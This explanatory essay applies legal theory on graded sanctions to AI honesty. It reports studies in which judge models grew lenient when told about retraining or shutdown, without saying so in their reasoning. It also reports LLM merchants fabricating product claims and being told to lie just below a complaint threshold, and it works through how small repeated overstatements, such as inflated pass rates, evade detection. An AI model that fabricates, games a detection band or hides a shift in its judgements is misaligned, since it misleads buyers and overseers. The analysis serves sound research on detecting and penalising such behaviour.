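Lando proposed in 2005 that sanctions should depend on the strength of the evidence, which would reduce the harm to innocent people. *Criminal procedure* compares two groups of convicts, one with a 99% probability of guilt and the other with 90%. A court could sentence everyone to four years, or give the first group five years and the second three. Both rules give one convict from each group a combined eight years, but the second lowers the expected punishment of innocent people from 0.44 to 0.35 years and raises that of guilty people from 7.56 to 7.65. This reasoning supports milder sanctions for small lies, where evidence of intent is weak.

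### Whether AI judges hesitate too

Applying Andreoni's argument to AI judges is an inference, and whether it holds depends on how the judge works. A program that compares a report with a log applies the same threshold whatever the sanction, though its developer might raise the threshold if heavier sanctions began to hurt honest agents. A language model acting as a judge might also become more lenient if its prompt describes the consequences of its verdict.

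Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether three judge models graded differently when told what their scores would lead to, using 1,520 answers of varying quality. They told the judges either that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. On subtly harmful answers from one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-32B flagged 33% when told nothing about consequences, 26% when told about retraining, 31% when told about shutdown and 23% when told about deployment. Across two safety benchmarks, the average drop in the share flagged was between 2.2 and 3.5 percentage points for each judge and message.

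The effect was largest on ambiguous answers, which fits the idea that doubt makes judges lenient. But the threat of shutdown produced no more leniency than the threat of retraining, and the promise of a reward produced about as much as either, so the judges did not seem to be weighing how much harm a wrongful verdict would do. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so a developer who read the reasoning might not notice the change.

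Prompts affect some judges much less than others. *SLMJury* (2026) assigned small models roles such as lenient or strict judge. Qwen3-14B's results varied by only 0.08% across six roles, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 10.2% in the lenient role because it began accepting wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. These instructions concerned the standard of judgement, not the consequences for the model under review, so they test Andreoni's idea only indirectly. A developer can avoid most of the risk by leaving the penalty out of the judge's prompt.

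### A penalty with a tolerance band

*How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm* (Rasmusen, 1995) shows that when wrongful convictions are counted as a loss, the best penalty can jump as harm increases instead of rising smoothly. A simple way to spare honest people is to impose no penalty below some level of suspicion.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, a July 2026 preprint by Yang, Wang and colleagues, tested such a rule in a simulated online market. Language models acted as merchants and wrote product listings based on real catalogues. Each merchant knew only some of its product's true attributes. Any attribute it added that was not in the product's full record, such as being waterproof, counted as a fabrication. Under competitive pressure, fabrication rates were 63% to 80% even when the prompt told the merchants to be honest.

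The platform in this market cannot check the attributes and sees only the rate of complaints. Some misled buyers complain, but so do some satisfied ones, by mistake. Each merchant has a reputation r between 0 and 1, and a higher reputation brings more sales. It recovers over time, but each round the platform subtracts a penalty of

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, τ is the highest rate the platform ignores, and c sets the overall strength. The slope λ makes the penalty heavier for merchants with better reputations. Yang and colleagues set τ at about 7.5% and λ at about 3.6. A merchant with a complaint rate of 7% therefore loses nothing. At a rate of 17.5%, a merchant with no reputation would face a penalty of 0.1c and one with a perfect reputation a penalty of 0.46c.

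Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation. To compensate, the penalty for each complaint above the tolerated rate is 4.6 times as heavy for the seller with a perfect reputation. This applies the multiplier principle, but the multiplier depends on the seller's reputation rather than on how false the claim is. Small fabrications go unpunished, in line with Mookherjee and Png's advice to permit some very minor acts.

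The tolerance band protected honest merchants completely:

| Policy | Sales an honest merchant kept |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| Tolerance band and slope | 100% |
| Three existing methods of tracking complaints | 96% each |
| Constant penalty | 91% |
| Slope without the tolerance band | 89% |

The slope without the band did worst, probably because mistaken complaints then hurt merchants with good reputations most, and honest merchants tend to have good reputations. The 100% figure follows largely from the design, since Yang and colleagues set the band above the rate of mistaken complaints. A real platform might have to estimate that rate from its merchants' records. The proposed method works only if nearly honest merchants are the largest group.

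### How the merchants responded

The penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants fabricated, but it still protected buyers because merchants with poor reputations sold less. To change the merchants' behaviour, Yang and colleagues added a note to the prompt after each loss of reputation, telling the merchant that its latest change to the listing was hurting it and that it should reverse the change. The note didn't mention honesty.

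When the merchants received only this note, they began fabricating again once their reputations recovered. When a version of the note stayed in the prompt, the share of added attributes that were fabricated fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. The comparison group faced no penalty and received a generic note at the same times.

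Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants were acting out of self-interest, because they restrained themselves only when fabrication reduced their sales. But merchants that faced no penalty were never told to reverse their last change, so some of the improvement may have come from following that instruction. Giving the same instruction to merchants whose reputations had not fallen would help separate the two explanations.

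The merchants' weights also stayed fixed, so the weak effect of the penalty alone is little evidence of what the same penalty would do in training.

A liar who knows the tolerated complaint rate can stay just inside it. Suppose 30% of misled buyers and 5% of satisfied buyers complain. If a merchant's fabrication misleads 10% of its buyers, the complaint rate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 7.5%, exactly the tolerated rate. Yang and colleagues measure harm as the share of buyers who choose a listing they would have passed over if it had been truthful. They calculate that an ideal liar inside the band does harm of 0.023 under their standard assumptions and 0.088 when only 30% of misled buyers complain. The band offers little protection once misled buyers complain only slightly more often than the tolerated rate.

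The language models could not exploit the band as precisely as the ideal liar. When Yang and colleagues told them to stay just inside it, without giving the exact limit, they fabricated too much, lost their reputations and did harm of 0.24 to 0.35. The four models, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, were all released in 2024 or 2025, and the main tests lasted only five or six rounds. A newer model, or one rewarded for sales over thousands of rounds of training, might come much closer.

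### Many small lies against one large one

A liar can repeat a tolerated distortion indefinitely. In the merchant market, an ideal liar misleads 2.3% of buyers each round, while a clumsy one misleads roughly 30% before losing its reputation. If sales are steady, the ideal liar does as much harm in 13 rounds as the clumsy one does in one. With the weaker detection, the ideal liar needs fewer than four rounds to do the same harm.

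The number of small lies that do as much harm as one large lie depends on how harm grows with the size of the lie. This growth determines, for example, whether an agent that overstates its pass rate by 2 points in each of 1,000 reports does more harm than one that overstates it by 70 points in one report and is accurate in the other 999.

| Harm of a lie of x points | 1,000 lies of 2 points | One lie of 70 points | Small lies that equal the large one |
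|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2,000 | 70 | 35 |
| x² | 4,000 | 4,900 | 1,225 |

If harm is proportional to the size of a lie, the small lies together do almost 29 times as much damage as the single large one. If harm grows with the square of the size, the large lie does slightly more damage, but adding another 225 small lies would make the totals equal.

Small lies do more harm than honest mistakes of the same size when figures are added together, because the lies all shift the total in the same direction. If a budget has 100 items with random honest errors of about 2 units each, the total is typically off by about 20. If an agent inflates every item by 2 units, the total is off by 200. If harm is equal to the square of the total error, the lies do 100 times as much harm.

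A developer can limit this damage by applying a narrower tolerance to averages than to single reports. In the earlier example with random errors, a liar would have to keep the average overstatement to about 1 point to stay below both limits.
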